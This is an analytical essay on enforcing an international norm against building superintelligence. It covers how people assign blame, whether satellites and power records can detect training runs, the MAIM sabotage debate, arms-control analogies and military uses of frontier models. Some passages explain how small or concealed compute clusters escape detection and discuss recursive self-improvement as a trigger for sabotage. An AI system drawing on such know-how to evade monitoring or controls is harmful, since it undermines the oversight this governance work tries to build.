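Whether anyone was hurt hardly affected how wrong the act seemed, but it considerably affected blame and punishment. *Mental states*, a recent review (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026), still cites the result on wrongness. A rule against superintelligence is meant to work before anyone is hurt, so an early breach would resemble the case where Jenny welds the metal but her partner happens to let go. People might think the breach very wrong and still not want to punish it much.

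Expecting harm also mattered more than wanting it. Hardly anyone who builds AI wants a catastrophe, but a developer who thinks one is quite likely and carries on would be judged badly by this standard. That gives executives a reason to stop talking about the danger, as the former defense secretary Des Browne accuses them of doing.

Cushman found that intent and harm mostly added to blame separately, despite expecting harm to matter mainly when the character had meant it. People gave a little blame to a character who had neither wanted nor expected the harm. This supports correcting the formula for expected stigma so that a merely reckless violator still receives some condemnation.

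Attribution looks closer to a precondition. In another experiment, Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, but the partner then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned. Volunteers blamed Jenny less than when nobody was burned. Cushman argues that an injury makes people look for whoever caused it, and that finding it was not Jenny partly clears her. Whether the character had caused the harm now explained 56 percent of the variation in blame.

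Cushman told the volunteers exactly what each character believed, but real audiences usually have to guess. Kupfer and colleagues note that people often infer others' beliefs from the outcome. After a disaster, a training run that had looked routine might look reckless.

In the model of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), people first notice that something has violated a norm and ask whether an agent caused it. If one did, they ask whether the agent acted intentionally, and the answer determines what they ask next. If the act was intentional, they consider the agent's reasons, and blame is slight when the reasons justify the act and severe when they do not. If it was unintentional, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the violation and could have done so. A gardener whose hose ran all night because the timer jammed can therefore still be blamed if he should have checked the timer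 and was able to.

This order fits the survey results on governments quite well. A government that issues a denial tries to end the inquiry at the question of who caused the event. One that offers an excuse concedes that it caused the event and did so intentionally, then argues about its reasons, which are harder to establish with a photograph or a witness. The order also means that proving intent does not settle the matter, because the government can still argue that the act was justified.

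Critics also have to justify their accusations. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes how communities set standards of evidence for blame because false or excessive accusations harm everyone involved. Blaming a great power has especially serious consequences, so governments may well demand more proof before doing so.

### The excuse that a rival would get there first

In the AI debate, the obvious excuse is that a rival would otherwise build superintelligence first. A government that used this excuse would be admitting that it was trying to build superintelligence itself, which would give its critics observability, attribution and intent. Based on Morse and Pratt's numbers, it might still be punished less than if it had denied everything.

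The excuse combines a factual claim, that a rival is close, with a moral claim, that this makes it right to race. Monitoring only the accused government's data centers cannot test either. Inspecting both countries would be much more useful because it could test the factual claim. If inspectors found that the rival had stopped, the accused government would have little basis for the excuse.

But the inspectors might find that the rival really was racing. If two countries each broke the rule for fear of the other, each would make the other's excuse true. Their critics would then have to argue that even a real race does not justify taking part. When the UN made that kind of argument, it recovered only about a third of the lost support for punishment. Critics could also point out that a catastrophe would be just as bad in either country. It is unknown whether that would persuade people, since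 none of these experiments involved AI or this excuse.

Attacking the rule might also work better for AI than it did in Morse and Pratt's surveys. They chose long-established laws against aggression and repression, and expect open attacks on a law to be most feasible when audiences are only weakly committed to it. A ban on superintelligence would be new, and many people would already have heard that it was a mistake.

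These surveys also measure what people say after reading a paragraph about an imaginary event, not what a government would do when punishment meant losing a trading partner. Support for sanctions or air strikes is also an imperfect measure of stigma, because someone can oppose bombing a country and still think its government disgraceful. The excuse about a rival may reduce people's wish to punish more than it reduces their contempt, or it may remove both. To find out, researchers would have to ask respondents what they thought of the violator as well as what they wanted done to it.

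## Whether outsiders can see a forbidden training run

In the survey about sunken oil tankers, overwhelming evidence removed most of the effect of Iran's denial. Anyone accusing a developer of a forbidden training run would need similarly strong evidence, and might have to collect it without access to the developer's site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the arms-control term "national technical means" for methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. Inspectors and monitoring devices on chips could reveal much more, but only with permission from the developer or its government.

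Outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than a training run. After the Soviet Union secretly exploded a nuclear device in Kazakhstan, British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Some senior American officials still did not want to believe the Soviets had tested a device until they saw other intelligence. According to the article, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for the first superintelligence. Heat from a computer does not show that it is being used for a training run, because every other use also produces heat.

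### What each signal reveals

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large-scale AI development needs big clusters of hardware, which outsiders can monitor more easily than data or algorithms. The computing power used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so the largest projects have become harder to overlook.

The most obvious sign of a training run is the data center. A large one has a big, flat, often pale roof like a warehouse's, but it has generators and cooling equipment instead of trucks at loading bays. A photograph can show that someone owns a major computing site and roughly when it will be ready.

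Power equipment gives a better idea of a facility's size. Analysts can compare a new substation with others of known capacity, or count gas turbines. Electricity records would show a high load that hardly varies between day and night, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Utilities in a rival country are also unlikely to share their records.

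Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat, so its cooling equipment also indicates how much computing the site can support. Analysts count the fans and chillers to estimate the site's power supply. They cannot see how fast the fans are turning, and some data centers have no clearly visible cooling equipment.

Sales records show who bought the chips but often not where they are. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large facilities it identified held only about 15 percent of the total. Owners may also rent their chips to others.

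Outsiders can learn what a laboratory hopes to do from its job advertisements and the movements of well-known researchers, and what it has done from its publications, if it chooses to publish. A lack of publications can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and guessed that the research had become secret. AI companies keep plenty of ordinary research private for commercial reasons, so their silence is a weaker clue.

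The outside of a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. A company can train a model there one month and use it to answer customers' questions the next, and the roof, substation and cooling towers will look the same. Under a limit on training, owning the data center would be legal, and only some of the work inside would break the rule.

### Two sites from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how much satellite images can show about data centers. One of its two cases is a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna planned to build 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the day before confirmed this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth.

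On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and later images suggest that the metal framing was only nearing completion around August. Khazna had first said that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it gave December 2026 as the end of an "initial project phase". The company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Still, its announcements ran ahead of the construction, which is a problem for anyone who would judge developers by their own announcements.

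The other site is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's xAI trains models on about 200,000 chips. Photographs showed a third substation about the same size as one the local utility had rated at 150 megawatts. The utility later confirmed that it expected to supply another 150 megawatts. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, putting the site's power between 200 and 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. At about a kilowatt per H100 chip, that would be enough for 200,000 to 500,000 chips.

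Memphis also provides a small example of a visible violation. The authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs arranged by local campaigners in spring 2025 showed 35. After people complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. xAI had little to dispute because the turbines stood outdoors, the permits specified a number and the site was known to be xAI's. Aircraft can fly over Memphis fairly freely, but a foreign government can close its airspace to such flights.

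The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes except the cars in the parking lot. Analysts may also struggle to find a large data center if they do not already know where it is. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can produce thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters, which could help show whether a site is operating, but not what it is running.

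### How small a site can be before it disappears

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning AI chips with the combined computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. The limit depends mainly on cooling. Such a site needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, but it usually has an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so the site would look unusual. A site with a tenth as many chips can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels.

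How much a site of that size could do before anyone noticed it is simple arithmetic. If $N$ chips each sustain $r$ useful operations a second, a run of $F$ operations takes

$$t = \frac{F}{N \times r}.$$

With 10,000 chips at $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes

$$t = \frac{10^{25}}{10^4 \times (4 \times 10^{14})} = 2.5 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}.$$

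A run of $10^{26}$ takes about 290 days. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, assuming a kilowatt per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to $10^{25}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 79 years |

Existing laws set thresholds at both of these amounts. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. California's law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, uses a threshold of $10^{26}$. Neither law bans training above its threshold, but developers who cross it take on duties such as assessing and reporting risks.

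If a treaty turned California's figure into a prohibition, outsiders would have a fair chance of finding the sites that could break it. A developer would need roughly 8,000 chips running for a year, which is close to the limit of detection. The European figure would be much harder to police, because 1,000 chips could pass it in ten months and satellites might well miss them. A lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety, but outsiders are less likely to see anyone break it. Some campaigners want to go lower than the European figure. Of the four proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review that specify a prohibited amount, one sets it at $10^{24}$, one at $10^{25}$ and two at $10^{27}$. The strictest would forbid a run that 1,000 chips could finish in a month.

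The figure of 10,000 is shaky because it comes from a single piece of open research, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one. But intelligence agencies may have better methods than anyone has published.

The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be hard to keep secret. They guess that about a million chips are unaccounted for, which is a very loose upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

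Finding a data center also doesn't prove that a forbidden training run took place there. An earlier estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which was probably too low. Most of them have nothing to do with training frontier models. A search would produce a long list of places where a violation was possible.

### The dispute over MAIM

Under MAIM, governments would have to use evidence like this to decide whether to sabotage a rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to start with covert interference in training runs and, if that fails, to escalate to physical attacks on data centers. They recognize that spies would have to tell a "destabilizing" project from a data center that only runs consumer services. They also hope the threat of sabotage will give states leverage to demand inspections, so that governments don't have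 to rely on espionage alone.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) doubts, for four reasons, that governments can see rivals' AI progress well enough to deter superintelligence. Compute, chips and data centers are poor proxies for progress, because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can matter as much. Progress may come in bursts, leaving too little time to detect a breakthrough and respond. Development is spread over at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone, some with several sites. Spying can itself raise tensions, because a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence can also steal the methods for getting there.

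Arnold's main example of a poor proxy is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent much less on it than American companies were spending on comparable models, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model R1 was built on, with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, about a fifth of the number needed for satellites to find them reliably.

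This is good evidence that a small cluster can produce an important model, but weaker evidence that outsiders could not have known about it, because DeepSeek published its methods and let anyone download its models. A passage that Arnold quotes from The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, suggests that American intelligence had not gone beyond "initial research". DeepSeek surprised officials while hiding very little, so a developer that tried harder to keep its work secret could presumably surprise them more.

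A false alarm could start a conflict. Arnold imagines the United States watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. American officials then sabotage the data centers, and China retaliates.

Hendrycks has suggested "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help, as the line that would trigger sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt frontier AI development, argues that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that a developer could approach the line so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. MIRI also considers the hope for inspections circular, because a state would need inspections to know whether its rival had crossed the line, but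 would have to threaten the rival over the line to get them. MIRI would instead draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would delay some of AI's benefits.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raise a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They fear that because neither side could tell when a rival had become dangerous, each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields. He would replace threats of sabotage with mutual restraint and resilience. His version of resilience includes concealing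 and dispersing AI infrastructure, which might make an attack less tempting but would also make a forbidden project harder to find.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Frightened governments would be tempted to strike anyway, so they think it is better to give those governments agreed steps short of war. They add that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the limit.

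The point about the race is fair and answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it does not make rival projects easier to see. The argument about timing is less secure, because a recursion lasting a year would help only if somebody noticed it early. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice an American takeoff that lasted months or years. However, he points out that many influential Chinese figures doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so they might see the evidence and misread it.

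Ambiguity is also more useful for threats than for stigma. A government that threatens sabotage can decide for itself when its rival has gone too far. Governments that want to condemn a rival together have to agree on what counts as a violation, and Schelling's puzzle about matching answers suggests this will be hard if the standard is vague. But a mistaken accusation does less damage than a mistaken missile strike, so governments could reasonably accuse a rival, or at least demand an explanation, on weaker evidence than they would need to attack it.

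### Why computing power reveals less over time

Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. An ability that takes $10^{27}$ FLOP today would take $10^{26}$ in a little over three years and $10^{25}$ in less than seven. A 290-day run would need 100,000 chips at first, then 10,000, then 1,000, by which point the project would be too small to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that regulators would have to keep lowering any limit on compute. Better chips and methods for training over slower connections also make detection harder, because developers can do the same computing at smaller or more scattered sites.

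The largest runs may continue to grow in the meantime. Outsiders could then see the leading projects easily while losing sight of developers a few years behind them. That would be reassuring only if no one but the leaders could build something dangerous.

A limit on training compute also misses the computation used when someone runs a model. Developers can get better answers by using more of it, for example by letting the model work on a problem for longer or make many attempts. This computation can take place in the data centers that serve ordinary customers, so if a treaty stopped new training but let companies keep selling existing models, a great deal of lawful activity could hide an unlawful run. MIRI adds that developers can improve a model considerably after its main training, through further training and through software that helps it act as an agent, and cannot always foresee the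 results themselves. Even an outsider who knew the exact size of a run might therefore be wrong about what the model could do.

Companies also use models internally before releasing them. The public usually learns what a model can do when it goes on sale, and by then the model may have spent months helping to build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this help has grown at the company. Its staff wrote their own code in 2021, later copied short passages from chatbots, and by 2025–2026 sometimes had AI agents write entire files. The account is detailed, but Anthropic chose what to include.

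Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models.

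Outsiders can see that Google is releasing models faster, but they cannot tell how much of the speed comes from AI and how much from extra chips or staff. Someone with access to the laboratory's internal records and unreleased models could probably work it out. Hendrycks and Khoja would count only fully autonomous research as a recursion, not research in which AI assists people. A foreign government trying to apply that distinction to Google DeepMind would have little evidence except photographs of data centers and statements by the company's chief.

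## Whether a commercial purpose can be told from a strategic one

An inspector with complete records of a training run might still not know its purpose. The run could produce a model for sale, a lasting advantage over rival states, or both, and the people paying for it may disagree about which they want.

### Grades of intent

Criminal lawyers deal with mixed aims by grading intent. The Model Penal Code, a template for US state laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, has four grades. People act with purpose when they are trying to cause a result, and with knowledge when they are practically certain it will follow, whether or not they want it. They are reckless if they consciously take a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice such a risk when they should have.

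A man who puts a bomb on an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo is acting for money, and he might be delighted if every passenger survived. But he knows they will die, and no jury would accept his commercial motive as a defense.

A company can pursue profit while knowing that its product will shift the balance of power between states. Whether that matters depends on what the norm forbids. If it forbids trying to build superintelligence, a company that sets out to build it has the forbidden purpose, and its wish to sell the result is only a motive. Critics would not need to tell a commercial purpose from a strategic one. If the norm forbids only bids for dominance, the same company could truthfully say that dominance was never its aim. Critics would then have to prove otherwise, or persuade people that knowingly bringing about dominance is as bad as seeking it.

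If a norm against building superintelligence required purpose, a company could escape blame by saying it was only making a better office assistant. Requiring knowledge would excuse nearly everyone, because developers cannot reliably foresee what a training run will produce. Recklessness seems the best fit. A developer would break the norm by training a model that it thought had a serious chance of becoming superintelligent. People would probably find that standard natural, since in Cushman's experiments expecting harm affected judgments of wrongness more than wanting it did. But recklessness covers only unjustifiable risks, so a developer could still argue that new medicines, or a rival's progress, justified the risk. A negligence standard would also cover developers who missed the danger. That might be reasonable for fines, but people are unlikely to shun a company that seems merely careless.

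### Silos, germs and models

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* compares dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell the military use from the civilian one. It is high when the two versions look different, come from different production lines, are kept in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

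When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely to catch a violation. If integration is also high, looking closely reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where they expect arms control to fail.

Long-range rockets stopped posing a detection problem because missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centers. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute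 this change mostly to the rockets themselves rather than to better spy satellites.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos, from 1970 | Easy | Low | Agreements with several kinds of verification |
| Biological agents, from 1953 | Hard | Low in armed forces, high in the economy | A ban without verification |
| Frontier AI, as Hickey places it | Usually hard, but varies by stage | High in both | No binding ban on superintelligence |

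Vaynman and Volpe's placement of biological agents in the dead zone is open to question, because they give chemical weapons the same two scores but place them outside it. The scores therefore cannot fully explain why the chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors.

Frontier AI is even harder to classify. Vaynman and Volpe did not score it, and their method might exclude it, because they leave out technologies such as electricity that only improve other weapons. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), a paper from OpenAI, applies their scheme to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A model for medical diagnosis could help sort casualties on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could help analyze intelligence. Hickey therefore rates distinguishability as fairly low, but expects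 it to vary as a model moves from training to deployment. In the later stages, a company's partners and its rules for users can give clues. Among the inputs to training, Hickey thinks compute offers the best chance of telling civilian from military use, though chips bought for climate modeling could serve military planners equally well. AI might also make the two easier to distinguish by helping analysts spot military activity.

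*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives a reason to be more pessimistic. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show what harm an AI system might do. Researchers are trying to find out how models work internally, but Fujimoto and Benz think the current methods are too immature to give evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

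However, a norm against superintelligence does not need quite the distinction these scholars are measuring. A superintelligence used only to write advertisements would violate the norm, while a simple program that steered a missile would not. Telling military from civilian use matters most if the norm depends on strategic purpose.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 makes legality depend on purpose. It bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than listing forbidden germs. This wording keeps vaccine research legal and covers agents discovered after 1972. But it means a flask of anthrax is lawful or unlawful depending on why someone has it.

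The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge biological weapons program, partly through Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

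American conduct also raised doubts. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a small bomb modeled on a Soviet design for spreading germs. Officials said the project was defensive because they wanted to learn how well such a weapon would work. That may well have been true, but an outsider who photographed the bomb could not have known it, and officials within the US government had disagreed about whether the treaty allowed the project. That year the United States also rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly to protect industrial and defense secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem with technology that civilian industry uses widely.

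People stigmatize biological weapons, so a purpose-based ban can support a strong norm. Such a ban works less well against a particular government that has a laboratory and a plausible explanation for it.

### A broken cable and a plausible story

On 25 December 2024 the tanker Eagle S, sailing from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, dragged its anchor about 90 kilometers through the Gulf of Finland and damaged five undersea cables. Finnish forces boarded the ship, and investigators later found its anchor on the seabed. The damage and the ship responsible were clear, but the officers disputed claims about what they had known.

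According to the *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025), prosecutors accused the captain and two officers of damaging the cables intentionally, but did not claim that anyone had dropped the anchor on purpose. They argued that the fastenings were so obviously worn that the officers must have thought it certain, or at least likely, that the anchor would fall. If the judges found only negligence, prosecutors wanted a conviction for negligent endangerment instead. Yet the court's press notice, *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025), reports "no allegation" of intentional damage, only of intentional neglect. Apparently the charges treated damage as intentional if the officers foresaw it, while the notice used the word only for damage they wanted. Diplomats who accuse a laboratory of an intentional violation will need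 to say which of these they mean.

The officers said the chief engineer had blamed mechanical trouble for the ship's loss of speed, and the captain said they had no motive. The court dismissed the case in October 2025 without deciding what the officers had intended. It classed the event as an "incident of navigation", which under the law of the sea only the ship's flag state or the sailors' home countries may prosecute.

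The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August 2026. According to a summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime law cases, the judges accepted that the anchor's fall could count as an accident but took a different view of what followed. The ship had already broken one cable when the Finnish authorities called it at 3:20 p.m. The crew falsely replied that both anchors were up, and the ship sailed on for more than three hours and broke the other four. *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the appeal was mostly about whether Finland had jurisdiction, so the ruling was not a finding of guilt. The judges sent the case back for trial, but *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the three men had already left Finland. Officials from several European countries also told Martin's publication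 that their governments were increasingly confident that Russia had not ordered the recent cable breaks in the Baltic.

In a similar case, on New Year's Eve 2025, the cargo ship Fitburg dragged its anchor about 130 kilometers across the same gulf and damaged two cables. In November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced its captain to three and a half years in prison and its boatswain to two years and ten months. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), a Finnish report, describes the court's reasoning. The anchor's locking mechanism worked, the anchor had been up when the ship left St. Petersburg, and the trail on the seabed ran back to the edge of Russian waters. Prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered anyone to lower the anchor, but the judges decided that both men must have known it was down and that the act was meant to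 do society as much harm as possible. The evidence that they knew sounds strong, but it is a much bigger step to infer that they wanted to do the greatest possible harm. The convictions also don't establish whether anyone ashore gave the two men orders.

In a third case, no court decided the question. Hong Kong prosecutors charged the captain of the Newnew Polar Bear with criminal damage after the ship's anchor hit a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia in 2023. His lawyers called it an accident. Prosecutors dropped the charge in November 2026, reportedly because they could not find key witnesses, and he was fined about $500 for breaking navigation rules. Mok (2026) gives the details in *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* and considers the outcome far too lenient.

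Although the three ships did much the same thing, judgments of their intent depended on whether equipment was worn or working, which court heard the case, and what the crew did after a warning. The response to a warning is the most useful of these factors for AI. A developer can plausibly say that it did not expect a forbidden ability to emerge, but it loses that excuse if it carries on after a regulator or its own safety team tells it that the ability is present. Outsiders may find it easier to prove what a company did after a warning than what its executives were thinking beforehand.

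### One model for shoppers and soldiers

The same frontier model can serve consumers and soldiers at the same time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a Palantir military system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours during the war that began in February 2026. Maven reportedly ran Claude, which Anthropic also sells to offices and programmers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school. Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

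Anthropic had also asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but an appeals court upheld another in September. The appeals majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

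The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic did not want its model put to certain military uses. It is also evidence that the company knew the armed forces were using the model, since it was negotiating the terms. Someone who blames a company only for its purpose might see a commercial firm with a customer it disagreed with, while someone who thinks knowledge is enough for blame would see a supplier to a war.

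DeepSeek raises the same problem in China. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, had unveiled an autonomous military vehicle powered by DeepSeek's AI. Earlier that year a senior US official had told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. If the official was right, DeepSeek had more than a commercial purpose. But the vehicle alone does not prove that DeepSeek helped the military willingly, because anyone may download its models, and Norinco would not have needed the company's help or permission.

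American companies can have the same problem. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Llama, a model that Meta had released for download on terms that forbade military use. If military use proved strategic intent, it would follow that Meta meant to arm China. Anthropic could at least argue with its customer about limits, which is hard for a company to do once anyone can download its model.

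### Signs of strategic intent

Other behavior might be better evidence of purpose than a model's list of users. Each sign in the table has an innocent explanation, but further evidence could make that explanation less believable.

| Behavior | Innocent explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about a training run | The company is protecting trade secrets from rivals and thieves | It also lies to auditors who have promised confidentiality |
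| State direction | The government is promoting a growing industry | Its targets concern military advantage rather than sales or adoption |
| Exclusive military access | Classified networks need a separate, secure version | The military version is far more capable than anything civilians can buy |
| Withholding a model from sale | The model is unsafe, unfinished or too expensive to run | The company gives it to the state, or uses it heavily to build a successor |

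Several signs together are more persuasive than one, but less so than they may seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially thinks a project has a one in five chance of being strategic, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each sign appears in 80 percent of strategic projects and 40 percent of commercial ones. Each sign then doubles the odds. If the signs are independent, four signs multiply the odds by 16, raising them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent.

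But the signs are probably not independent, so all four together may amount to only one piece of evidence. One classified contract could lead an ordinary company to keep a project secret, take instructions from officials, build a version for the army and keep it off the market. If a tenth of commercial projects have such a contract, at least a tenth of them will show all four signs, compared with about 41 percent of strategic projects ($0.8^4$). Seeing all four signs then raises the odds of a strategic purpose by a factor of at most about four, to roughly even.

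### Whether scale gives the game away

Some people would infer intent from a project's size instead of investigating further. They think nobody would build such enormous data centers just to sell chatbots. A similar inference works for biological weapons, which is why the Biological Weapons Convention mentions quantities. A vaccine laboratory might need a few grams of anthrax, so a government with tons of it would need to justify the amount.

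The strength of the inference depends on how likely a peaceful project would be to reach the same size:

$$\frac{P(\text{strategic} \mid \text{scale})}{P(\text{commercial} \mid \text{scale})} = \frac{P(\text{strategic})}{P(\text{commercial})} \times \frac{P(\text{scale} \mid \text{strategic})}{P(\text{scale} \mid \text{commercial})}$$

Suppose the odds that a project has a weapons or strategic purpose start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. If half of weapons programs but only one peaceful laboratory in 200 would hold tons of anthrax, finding that much multiplies the odds by 100, to 25 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent. If 90 percent of strategic projects would attempt a very large training run, but so would 60 percent of commercial projects at the frontier, observing one multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

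The commercial figure is high because, as Hickey notes, models improve with more training compute. A company with purely commercial aims would still have good reason to keep up with its rivals' growing training runs. Vaccine research needs only a limited amount of anthrax, but there is no obvious limit on how much computing a profitable AI company could use. Scale would be better evidence of a strategic purpose if a state paid for a vast cluster with no customers and no prospect of any. A small project may also have a strategic purpose, as DeepSeek's success with a small cluster suggests.

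The scale of a training run is better evidence of recklessness than of strategic purpose. A company that spends billions of dollars on a run presumably expects the model to be much more capable than the last one, and has almost certainly asked its researchers how capable it will be. The company may only want to sell the result, but it would struggle to convince anyone that it had never considered the risk of building something far more powerful.

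## Who is blamed when many firms and states share the work

Critics who could show that a training run was reckless would still have to decide whom to blame, because everyone involved could say that someone else made the important decision. The developer did not make the chips, may not own the data center, and probably spent other people's money. Its government may have welcomed the project without ordering it.

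### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described what he called the problem of many hands in government. So many officials contribute to a modern state's policies, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. In the worst cases, no person or firm chose the outcome, and none could have prevented it alone.

People often blame whoever is in charge, or the organization as a whole. Thompson thinks both distort responsibility. Blaming the boss can punish someone who could not have prevented the harm, while blaming the whole organization treats an engineer who objected and the manager who overruled her as equally guilty. He would rather ask whether each person helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

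Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects many of the usual excuses, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in large organizations, where one employee can easily replace another. But if it excuses one person, it also excuses every replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else was ready to step in. By that test, a cloud company that knowingly rents out chips for a forbidden training run helps to cause it, even if a competitor would have taken the contract.

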